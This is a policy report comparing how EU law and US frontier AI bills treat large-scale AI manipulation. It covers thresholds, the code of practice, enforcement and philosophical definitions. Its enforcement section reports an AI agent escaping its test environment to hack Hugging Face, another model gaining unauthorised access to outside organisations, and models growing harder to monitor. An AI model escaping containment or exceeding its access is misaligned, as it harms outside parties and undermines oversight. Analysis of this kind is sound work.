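# Manipulation as a Systemic AI Risk in EU Law, and Its Absence from US Frontier AI Bills

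## The two legal approaches and the models they cover

The European Union and a few US states now regulate the companies that build the most capable AI models. Both expect those companies to look for serious risks in a model and explain what they do about them, but they differ on which risks count. EU rules include manipulation, roughly the use of a model to distort what large numbers of people believe or do, and treat damage to democratic processes as part of the danger. US state laws of this kind, and most of the bills in Congress, define serious risk by deaths, injuries, property damage and a few causes such as weapons and cyberattacks. A model that swung an election only by talking to people would therefore be a recognised type of risk under EU rules but probably not under California law.

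### How the laws pick out a model

EU law uses the term "general-purpose AI model". The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines this as a model that shows "significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The language model behind a chatbot is the standard example, since the same model can draft a letter, translate it and write software. Americans usually say "frontier model", which covers only the most capable models.

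To find the top of the range, both sides count arithmetic. Training a model means adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, while the model processes text. The work consists of additions and multiplications that engineers call floating-point operations. A common rule of thumb puts the total at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, had 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

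6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

Llama 3.1 405B's training total is above the EU's legal threshold and below California's. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* puts the threshold for California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), at 10^26.

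The two thresholds also have different legal effects. California's defines a frontier model, so a model below 10^26 is not one, however capable it may be. The EU's only creates a presumption. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The underlying test is whether a model matches or exceeds the most advanced models, so the standard rises as models improve. The 10^25 threshold stays the same until the Commission changes it, and it was still in the text as amended to July 2026.

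Computing power is a rough proxy for ability. *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (European Commission, 2024) quotes an estimate that training at the scale of the EU's threshold cost tens of millions of euros when the threshold was adopted. Better algorithms can produce the same ability with fewer operations, which is one reason Article 51 lets the Commission revise the threshold. California also considers company size, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings reports that some critics expect companies to stay just under either the computing or the revenue threshold.

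### Three European instruments

The AI Act is a regulation, so it binds companies directly in every member state. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of it concerns particular uses of AI, which it sorts into four levels of risk. It bans nine practices, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists harmful manipulation and deception first. A separate chapter covers AI models. It applies to providers, meaning anyone who develops a model and puts it on the EU market under their own name, including American companies. A provider whose model carries systemic risk must evaluate the model, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties began on 2 August 2025. The Act as adopted delayed fines on model providers for another year. The fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

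The Act is vague about what "assess and reduce" means in practice, so the Commission published a code of practice on 10 July 2025 to give more detail. According to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the code is voluntary, but regulators will treat adherence to it as evidence that a company complies with the Act. Companies that don't sign, as Meta said that month it would not, must still obey the Act and show compliance some other way. The code's chapter on safety and security requires every signatory with a systemic-risk model to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The company estimates the likelihood and severity of each risk, then compares the result with capability tiers it defined in advance. It should release the model only if every risk is at an acceptable level.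 The company decides what is acceptable, and the public sees little of the reasoning because signatories publish summaries only under limited conditions. California covers fewer kinds of harm but requires large developers to post their safety frameworks publicly.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is older and governs online services that carry other people's content. It has applied in full since February 2024. Its strictest duties fall on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Once a year, these companies must assess the systemic risks of their services, including effects on elections and public debate. They must then reduce those risks, for instance by changing how they recommend posts or sell advertising. Fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover. Many of the American complaints about European censorship are aimed at this law.

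The DSA makes platforms responsible for how their services spread material, while the AI Act makes model providers responsible for what their models can do, wherever people use them. Google is both a platform and a model provider. When a model is built into one of the largest platforms, a recital of the AI Act (an explanatory paragraph that precedes the articles) allows compliance with the DSA to count towards the AI Act's duties for models, unless the model brings significant risks that the DSA does not cover.

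### The American position in December 2026

Three states have passed frontier AI laws, but only California's, SB 53, is in force. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a plan for finding and reducing catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model before its release. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within fifteen days, or within twenty-four hours if the public is in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

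New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, according to a guide by the risk and insurance publisher IRMI. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and the law firm Davis Polk (2026) says it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), and will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that. Illinois followed on 6 July with a law that also takes effect in 2027. Beyond disclosure, it requires yearly independent audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026).

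The three laws share a common logic. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the means to check what the companies claim. The approach is partly meant to collect evidence for later laws. This matters for manipulation because a disclosure law produces evidence only about the risks it requires companies to look for.

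Congress has passed no general statute on frontier models. For most of 2026, members argued over whether a federal law should displace state laws. A White House framework in March, summarised by Biometric Update, held that states should not regulate AI development at all because it is inherently interstate and bears on national security. In June two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed suspending state laws on model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, with Trahan among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill would set uniform national rules on audits, incident reports and catastrophic risk. A Senate draft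 described in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) would also have overridden state laws. By mid-September eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

By early December the leading proposals had changed. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count three serious contenders: the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House discussion draft; Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act; and a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan. Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. MONITOR would go furthest, requiring companies to get approval before releasing any advanced model.

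The executive branch has meanwhile relied on voluntary measures. Newsday (2026) reported that an order President Trump signed in June lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, but only if the developer agrees. On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of that month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the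 pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

According to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, one aim of the promised controls is that models should not "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This aim concerns intrusion and control. None of the dated commitments mentions persuasion.

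### Timeline

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 17 February 2024 | The DSA begins to apply in full |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | The AI Act's first bans take effect |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the code of practice |
| 2 August 2025 | The AI Act's duties for model providers begin |
| 29 September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 |
| January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
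| 27 March 2026 | New York's governor signs the final RAISE Act |
| June 2026 | Trump signs the order on voluntary vetting of models |
| 6 July 2026 | Illinois's governor signs the state's frontier AI law |
| 23 July 2026 | House members introduce the FRONTIER Act |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House accord |
| 19 November 2026 | House members release an outline of the SAFE AI Act |
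| 3 December 2026 | The accord's signatories agree on their first deadlines |

### A case to test the laws on

Suppose that in the weeks before a close election, an operator who conceals his identity buys ordinary access to a frontier model and uses it to talk with two million voters. The model picks up what each voter cares about and adapts its arguments accordingly. Some of what it says is false, but much of it is true, and most of it is the sort of thing a neighbour could lawfully say. Nobody is hurt and no property is damaged. The model follows the operator's instructions and does not break into any computer system.

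The company that built the model has no part in the plan. It sells the model in both the EU and California, earns well over $500 million a year, and used more than 10^26 operations in training. Under these assumptions the company meets the thresholds of both laws, so any difference in how they treat the case must come from the harms they cover.

If one in a hundred of those voters switched from one candidate to the other, the margin would move by 40,000 votes. Experiments would have to show whether a model can cause that shift.

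Election law may apply to the operator of such a campaign, if the operator can be identified. The DSA imposes duties on a very large social network where the conversations take place, but it is much less useful to regulators if they take place by text message or on the operator's own website. The model's provider is involved wherever the conversations take place, and it is the party that frontier AI laws regulate.

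One question is whether a frontier AI law should cover this kind of harm. Another is whether it could do so without an official, or a company anxious to please officials, judging what a model may say. The second question hardly arises with nerve agents, because lawful political campaigns depend on persuasion but not on explaining how to make a nerve agent. A person could think the voter case a grave harm and still oppose a law against it because they doubt that anyone could enforce it without policing opinion.

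## What counts as a systemic risk in EU law

A provider has to look for manipulation risks in its model only if those risks meet the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. Article 3(65) sets three conditions. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have "a significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to fundamental rights, health, safety, security or "the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from the company that trains a model, through the businesses that build products on it, to the people who use them.

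The definition does not mention manipulation or elections, so it can cover them only through its references to fundamental rights or society as a whole. The texts that mention them by name have less legal force than the definition.

### The three conditions

Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm, but gives no formula for combining them. A common method is to multiply the two, which treats a 1 percent chance of harm to ten million people as equal to certain harm to 100,000. A company could reasonably give more weight to the unlikely disaster, and the Act allows that. Reasonably foreseeable effects also count, so a company cannot wait for harm to happen.

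High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It is unclear what makes a risk "specific" to these capabilities. On a strict reading, a risk counts only if weaker models do not pose it. Help with designing a virus would arguably count, since older models could not give much, while biased hiring advice arguably would not, since weak models give that too. On a looser reading, a risk counts if it grows as models improve. Recital 110 supports the looser reading, because it describes systemic risks as increasing with a model's capabilities and reach.

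The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety and security chapter leaned towards the strict reading. The *Safety & Security Chapter* page of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, reproduces the statement they issued with the final text. The experts called the link to frontier capabilities the core of the definition and wrote that they had drafted the chapter for only 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years, and said the Commission should therefore make clear that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier.

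Whether manipulation counts as a systemic risk therefore depends largely on whether more capable models are more persuasive, which only experiments comparing models can settle. If a small model that anyone can download persuades people about as well as a frontier model does, a provider can argue that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities.

The clause that refers to an "impact on the Union market" allows that impact to arise from harm to rights or to society, so an effect on an election can apparently qualify even if nobody loses money. It is less clear whether harm to society is sufficient by itself or whether someone must also explain how it affects the market, and no court has yet had to decide this.

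The value-chain condition is easier to meet because thousands of products can run on one model, and a weakness in the model will tend to reappear in many of them.

### What binds and what guides

Recital 110 is more explicit about democracy. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 110* page, systemic risks include negative effects on democratic processes and "the dissemination of illegal, false, or discriminatory content". The recital also lists dangers that international approaches have identified so far, including weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful bias, and the facilitation of disinformation "with threats to democratic values and human rights".

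The recitals in a law's preamble give the reasons for the law and help courts interpret its articles. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a preamble has no binding legal force and cannot justify departing from the articles. So recital 110 supports the view that "society as a whole" includes elections, but the risk from a chatbot's false statements must still meet the three conditions of Article 3(65) to count as systemic.

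The binding duty is in Article 55. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page, providers must evaluate their models, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". They may rely on the code of practice only until a harmonised standard is available. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request, and meeting one would give providers a legal presumption of compliance that Article 55 does not attach to the code.

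| Text | Legal force | What it contains on manipulation and democracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 3(65) | Binding | Neither by name; covers fundamental rights and society as a whole |
| Article 55 | Binding | Neither by name; duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks |
| Recital 110 | Guides interpretation | Democratic processes, false content, disinformation |
| Code, Appendix 1.1 | Voluntary | Democratic processes, freedom of expression, false and hateful content |
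| Code, Appendix 1.4 | Voluntary | Harmful manipulation as a specified systemic risk |

A company that has not signed the code can therefore accept the duty to assess systemic risks but deny that manipulation is one of them, an argument that signatories have given up. The Commission could respond by citing recital 110 and the fact that the company's competitors treat manipulation as a systemic risk.

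### How a risk gets onto a signatory's list

Measure 2.1 of the code first requires the company to list any risks that its model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, the five interests listed in Article 3(65). The company must consider research, past incidents, experience with similar models, and information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on models.

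The company then examines the nature and sources of each risk. Appendix 1.2 repeats the three conditions of Article 3(65) as essential characteristics and adds six others that strengthen the case for calling a risk systemic:

- it grows with the model's capabilities;
- it grows with the model's reach;
- it can materialise faster than anyone can respond;
- it can set off other risks;
- it is hard to reverse;
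- it lets a few people cause disproportionate harm.

Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources of risk, including a model's ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive, its tendency to produce misinformation, and the number of people who use it. A company that considers all this in good faith may conclude that none of the risks it found are systemic.

Signatories must list the four specified systemic risks in Appendix 1.4 regardless of what their search finds. One of these is harmful manipulation, roughly the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do. A signatory that thinks its model is unpersuasive must still assess this risk before it can conclude that the risk is acceptable.

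The examples that Appendix 1.1 gives for the open search matter to the argument over censorship. They include risks *to* freedom of expression and information, non-discrimination, privacy and democratic processes, as well as risks *from* "illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising, or false content". A critic of EU rules can point out that much hateful or false speech is lawful, yet the code has companies treat it as a possible source of systemic risk. A defender can reply that the same sentence in the appendix protects freedom of expression, so a model that refuses to discuss lawful political opinions could itself pose a risk that the provider must consider.

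Each of them has read the text correctly. The code has no rule for cases where protecting one interest damages another, for example when a filter that blocks election falsehoods also blocks accurate criticism of how officials ran the vote. The company must first decide how to balance the interests, and the AI Office can question its decision afterwards. The examples only help companies search for risks. A category of false content becomes a systemic risk only if it meets the conditions in Appendix 1.2, and most falsehoods a chatbot produces would fall far short of them.

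### From scenario to release

Once manipulation is on the list, the signatory follows the same steps as for nerve agents or cyberattacks. Under Measure 2.2, it writes concrete scenarios of how the harm might come about. One might describe a political party's consultant using the model to hold individual conversations with undecided voters. The signatory also gathers what is already known from published studies, incident records and interviews with experts.

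Measure 3.2 then requires "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations of the model. The methods can include sets of questions, simulations, attempts by testers to break the safeguards, and studies of how much more people can do with the model's help. The company must also include open-ended testing to find behaviour it did not anticipate. It uses the scenarios and results to estimate how likely and how severe the harm is. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate", so two companies can describe very different levels of danger in the same terms.

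The estimate is used in a decision under Measure 4.1, which treats the specified risks more strictly than the others. For every risk on its list, a signatory should define systemic risk tiers. These must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and must include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. If tiers do not suit a risk, the signatory may use other criteria, but only where "the systemic risk is not a specified systemic risk".

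A provider may therefore judge the risk of discrimination by a broader standard, but for manipulation it must state in advance a measurable level of ability that would change what the provider does. For instance, a tier might begin where the model, in conversation, shifts political opinions by a stated amount more than trained human canvassers do. The code lets the provider choose the amount but requires a justification and a safety margin that allows for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that users get around.

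Under Measure 4.2, a company may develop, release or use a model only if its risks are acceptable. If they are not, the company must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that can withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. Its examples include removing material from the training data, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse some requests, and giving early access only to users the company has vetted.

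In a model report to the AI Office, the company must justify why the risks are acceptable, describe the conditions under which that justification would fail, and attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Under Measure 7.1, it must also describe how it intends the model to behave, including the principles the model should follow, the topics on which it should refuse instructions, and the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions the model receives before any user input. The AI Office thus learns which topics a model will decline to discuss. The company chooses those topics, though that does not settle whether the disclosure amounts to control over content.

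The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market. For its most capable models, the company must update the report at least every six months unless an exception applies, such as when the model's abilities have not changed. A signatory that has done all this can still release a persuasive model if it can defend its tiers and its conclusion.

### How the list of risks changed

The drafters published three drafts before the final code, and changed how they treated manipulation and fundamental rights between versions. The first draft, from November 2024, listed six mandatory types of systemic risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; the automation of AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The entry on persuasion also covered large-scale disinformation and misinformation, with election interference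 and loss of trust in the media as examples.

By the third draft, in March 2025, four mandatory risks remained. Automated AI research had become part of loss of control. Manipulation stayed, but its definition now focused on the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour rather than on false information as such. Discrimination moved to a separate list of risks that providers only had to consider including, along with other threats to fundamental rights.

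Civil society groups and several of the Act's negotiators objected. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, and other legislators wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. They argued that if the code made assessing risks to rights and democracy voluntary, it would rewrite a law that legislators had already agreed on.

The final code of July 2025 made a partial concession to critics who thought earlier drafts too narrow. Signatories now commit to looking for all five types of risk, so they can no longer skip fundamental rights altogether. The code did not restore discrimination to the list of four mandatory risks, even though recital 110 lists harmful bias in the same sentence as weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. Critics can fairly object that a company decides for itself whether any risk to rights is systemic,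 but must treat cyberattacks as systemic.

The drafters could defend their choice by pointing to the word "specific". Discrimination by automated systems long predates frontier models, and other EU laws deal with it, including the AI Act's own rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment. But manipulation also predates frontier models, so the same argument would exclude it unless advanced models do something new, such as holding millions of individually tailored conversations at once.

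Criticism that the code went too far came mainly from industry. In July 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said it went far beyond the Act and created legal uncertainty for developers. He was objecting to the code as a whole, but his point about uncertainty applies especially to risks that are not physical. Engineers agree far less on when persuasion becomes distortion than on what counts as a working exploit, and a company that guesses wrong may face a fine.

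### Who signed

The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and companies may sign them separately. By early August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed all three. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and called the copyright provisions overreach. Meta refused to sign any of it. The European Commission wrote in its guidance on the enforcement powers that most of the relevant providers had signed the code and were implementing it.

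Because the specified risks are in the safety and security chapter, xAI has the same commitments on manipulation as Google or OpenAI. Meta has made no such commitments and would have to persuade the Commission that its own way of assessing systemic risks is adequate. When setting a fine, the Commission must also consider any commitments the company made under a code of practice.

### Enforcement since August 2026

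The duties had applied for a year before the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. During that year, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. It still prefers these dialogues and reserves its formal powers for cases where they are not enough.

The AI Office starts by demanding information. If the answers fall short, it can examine the model itself. It may appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. An evaluation can also begin with a warning from the Scientific Panel, whose 60 independent experts took up their posts in June, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Detailed rules for evaluations and for proceedings that could end in a fine came into force on 10 August,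 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page.

The Commission may also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can request measures to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" (European Commission, *Article 93*). For manipulation, the AI Office would probably need its own evidence that the model can change what people believe or do. This evidence takes longer to gather than proof that a model can break into a server, because it requires human subjects.

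The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could owe €600 million. According to the Commission's *Article 101* page, the provider must have broken the rules intentionally or negligently. The Commission can also fine a provider for giving misleading answers or refusing access. It must show the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

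The European Commission's AI Office, which would do this work, is small. Before the powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had recommended 100 people for the safety unit and 200 for implementing the whole Act.

The Commission first used its powers in late August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Virkkunen had sent requests to some developers of the most advanced models, without naming them. The questions covered protecting models from theft, giving outside evaluators access, handling outside safety recommendations, and monitoring models after release. Separate requests about copyright went to more than 30 companies.

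By October the AI Office was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about specific incidents (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). Over the summer an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. Further questions in November covered the number of incidents, where the EU was affected, what the companies had changed in response, and reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

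The Commission has taken a firm tone in public. In September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Bloomberg's sources said that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). On 6 December the Commission's official position was still that it had only requested information and was assessing the replies.

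It is uncertain whether the Act covers these incidents. Constantin cites lawyers who argue that its research exemption covers testing. The definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Yet Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development", and signatories of the code accept that their assessments start before release. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission might treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

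None of these requests is reported to concern manipulation. The question about monitoring models after release could reveal influence campaigns, but the first cases concern loss of control and cybersecurity, which is unsurprising after a summer in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. This focus also means that nobody outside the AI Office and the companies knows how strictly the Office judges the companies' work on manipulation. In a letter that Uuk summarises, several civil society groups and researchers complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

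### The voter campaign under the definition

Suppose the concealed operator from the earlier example uses a frontier model to talk with two million voters in a member state's national election. The research exemption does not apply because the model is already on sale. Its training used more than 10^26 operations, so the law presumes that it has high-impact capabilities.

The provider's best argument is that the risk is not specific to the frontier model's advanced abilities, which may have contributed little if the operator could have run the same campaign with a cheaper, weaker model. The Commission could answer that more capable models are better at remembering each voter's concerns and adjusting arguments over a long conversation. Experiments could support either side, and the result might change from one generation of models to the next.

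Whether the impact is significant is also open to debate. Two million people are less than half a percent of the EU's population of about 450 million, and Article 55 refers to systemic risks at Union level. But a national election helps decide which ministers vote on EU laws in the Council, and the provider has to assess what its model makes possible across all customers and countries. A second operator could buy the same access the next day, which also largely meets the condition that the risk can spread at scale.

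Much of what the model tells voters is true, but this matters little because Article 3(65) does not refer to falsehood and recital 110 lists effects on democratic processes separately from false content. The risk probably qualifies as systemic under the Act, although a provider that has not signed the code could contest, with some chance of success, whether it meets the definition's specificity and impact requirements.

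A signatory could not avoid the assessment in that way, because harmful manipulation is on its list regardless. But the campaign alone would not prove that the company broke a rule. The Commission would look at whether the company had considered such a scenario beforehand, tested the model properly, set a defensible tier and chosen safeguards that matched the risk.

The provider would have to report the campaign afterwards if it counted as a serious incident. Article 3(49) defines serious incidents by their results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Distorting an election is not on the list. If the operator had unlawfully used data about voters' political opinions, the breach of data protection law might count, and a signatory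 would have 15 days to report it. If he had used only what voters chose to tell the chatbot, and handled it lawfully, the provider might have no incident to report, even if it discovered the campaign and believed it had changed the election result.

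## What the EU means by harmful manipulation

Every signatory of the code has to assess harmful manipulation, using the three-sentence definition in Appendix 1.4, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full. The risk comes from enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through "persuasion, deception, or personalised targeting" aimed at "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". It includes significantly improving these abilities, particularly over long conversations and where people are "unaware of or cannot reasonably detect such influence". The stated concern is that such abilities could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights.

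### The definition phrase by phrase

The word "enabling" means a provider has to consider how other people could use its model to manipulate people, even if the provider doesn't intend any manipulation. It has the same duty for weapons and cyberattacks.

The code's glossary does not define "strategic". The word ordinarily means planned in pursuit of a goal, which would exclude a model that gives the wrong election date because its training data is outdated. The definition does not specify whose plan counts. The plan will usually be the operator's, but it could be the provider's or even the model's own, since Appendix 1.3 lists a model's tendency to manipulate among the sources of systemic risk.

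The hardest term to interpret is "distortion", which the glossary also leaves undefined. To call a belief distorted, one has to compare it with something. If that is what the person would have believed without talking to the model, every successful argument is a distortion, including a good teacher's. Another option is to compare it with what the person ought to believe on the evidence. Sound arguments then distort nothing, but someone has to decide what the evidence supports, and in politics that is often what is in dispute. A third option is to consider how the person reached the belief. Influence then distorts when it damages someone's ability to weigh information and make up their own mind, whatever they conclude. This seems the best reading, because the AI Act's ban on manipulation works in a similar way.

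The distortion can affect "behaviour or beliefs", so a change of opinion is enough. Distorting a voter's opinion of a candidate would count even if the voter then stayed at home for unrelated reasons.

The definition gives no number for "large populations". Two million voters would surely qualify, but a few hundred pensioners persuaded by a chatbot to hand over their savings probably would not. It also does not list the "high-stakes decision-makers" it covers. Ministers, generals and central bankers are the obvious candidates, and targeting one of them is enough to meet this part of the definition.

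Because the list of means uses "or", persuasion without deception is enough to satisfy that part of the definition. PPC Land's *EU clarifies boundary between influence and manipulation under AI Act* summarises the work of the legal researcher Théo Antunes, who distinguishes five ways an AI system can influence people. He considers persuasion, meaning convincing someone by logical reasoning, the only one with positive connotations. The code lists persuasion beside deception and does not expressly exempt truthful persuasion.

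The glossary defines deception as model behaviours that "systematically produce false beliefs in others". A model could do that without stating anything false, by selecting facts that together create a false impression.

The word "particularly" marks hidden influence as more worrying, but under the code, people who know exactly what is talking to them can still be targets of harmful manipulation.

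The word "harmful" in its name is the definition's only clear reference to harm. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) was narrower. It covered distortion that led people to a decision they would not otherwise have taken and that caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm on a large scale". It also directed companies to the techniques that Article 5 of the Act bans. The final text dropped all of this and added beliefs, which made the definition broader and vaguer. A recital of the final code partly restores the role of harm. It asks signatories to consider how probable and how severe the harm is when they have doubts about Appendix 1. A company can therefore conclude that a kind of influence is manipulative but poses little risk.

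### Philosophical accounts of manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative, and each of the main accounts would change the EU definition.

In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator covertly steers someone's decision by exploiting weaknesses in how that person makes decisions. A persuader openly offers reasons and a coercer openly removes options, but a manipulated person does not see what is influencing them. Nissenbaum's keynote on the subject to European telecoms regulators appears in BEREC's *Manipulative practices*.

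This account would make concealment a requirement rather than an aggravating feature, and would also require the exploitation of a weakness. An openly partisan chatbot would then fall outside the definition. The usual objection is that some manipulation is done openly. For example, a man whose mother makes him feel guilty for not visiting may know exactly what she is doing and visit her anyway.

An older tradition focuses on how manipulation affects the target's reasoning. Joseph Raz wrote in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that manipulation leaves a person's options unchanged but perverts the way they reach decisions. In the strictest version, manipulation bypasses reason altogether, as with an image flashed too briefly to notice. A looser version also includes subverting reason, for instance by frightening someone until they badly overestimate a danger. Leiser (2024) applies a similar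 idea to online platforms, describing designs that exploit psychological vulnerabilities and lead users into decisions contrary to their intentions.

An account of this kind would supply the missing definition of "distortion" and exclude honest argument from the means of manipulation. Moti Gorin's *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014) challenges that exclusion. In one of Gorin's cases, a man wants an acquaintance dead and knows that the acquaintance would kill himself if he stopped believing in God, so the man gives him good arguments for atheism. Every step appeals to reason, and it still looks like manipulation. If Gorin is right, the drafters had grounds not to exempt truthful persuasion. But the fault in this case lies in the speaker's purpose, which a regulator may have no way to know.

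In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), Cass Sunstein calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. The influence need not be hidden or false. Under this definition, a model that sets out reasons and gives people time to consider them would not be manipulative, even if it changed millions of minds. Many ordinary campaign advertisements would be manipulative to some degree, because they rely on fear or pride and a few seconds of attention. Sunstein recognised that manipulation in this sense is a familiar part of life and that the law mostly leaves it alone.

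### The separate ban in Article 5

The AI Act also bans some manipulation outright. Article 5(1)(a) has applied since February 2025, and it concerns AI systems, meaning products such as a finished chatbot, rather than the models inside them. It binds companies that use a system as well as those that sell it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out four conditions, all of which must hold:

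1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The distorted behaviour causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person, another person or a group.

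The technique must also have a plausible causal link to the harm, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* treats as a fifth condition. Fines for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum percentage for breaches of the rules on models. The Commission gives the size of these fines as one reason to read the ban narrowly, though its guidelines are not binding (Radel-Cormann, 2025, *Prohibited AI practices*).

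Despite the word "purposefully", no human has to intend the manipulation. The European Commission notes that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or because human raters reward the results. Incidental manipulative behaviour falls outside the ban if the provider took suitable precautions. A chatbot's invented facts generally fall outside it too, if the company has warned users and does not deploy the system in a sensitive setting such as an election.

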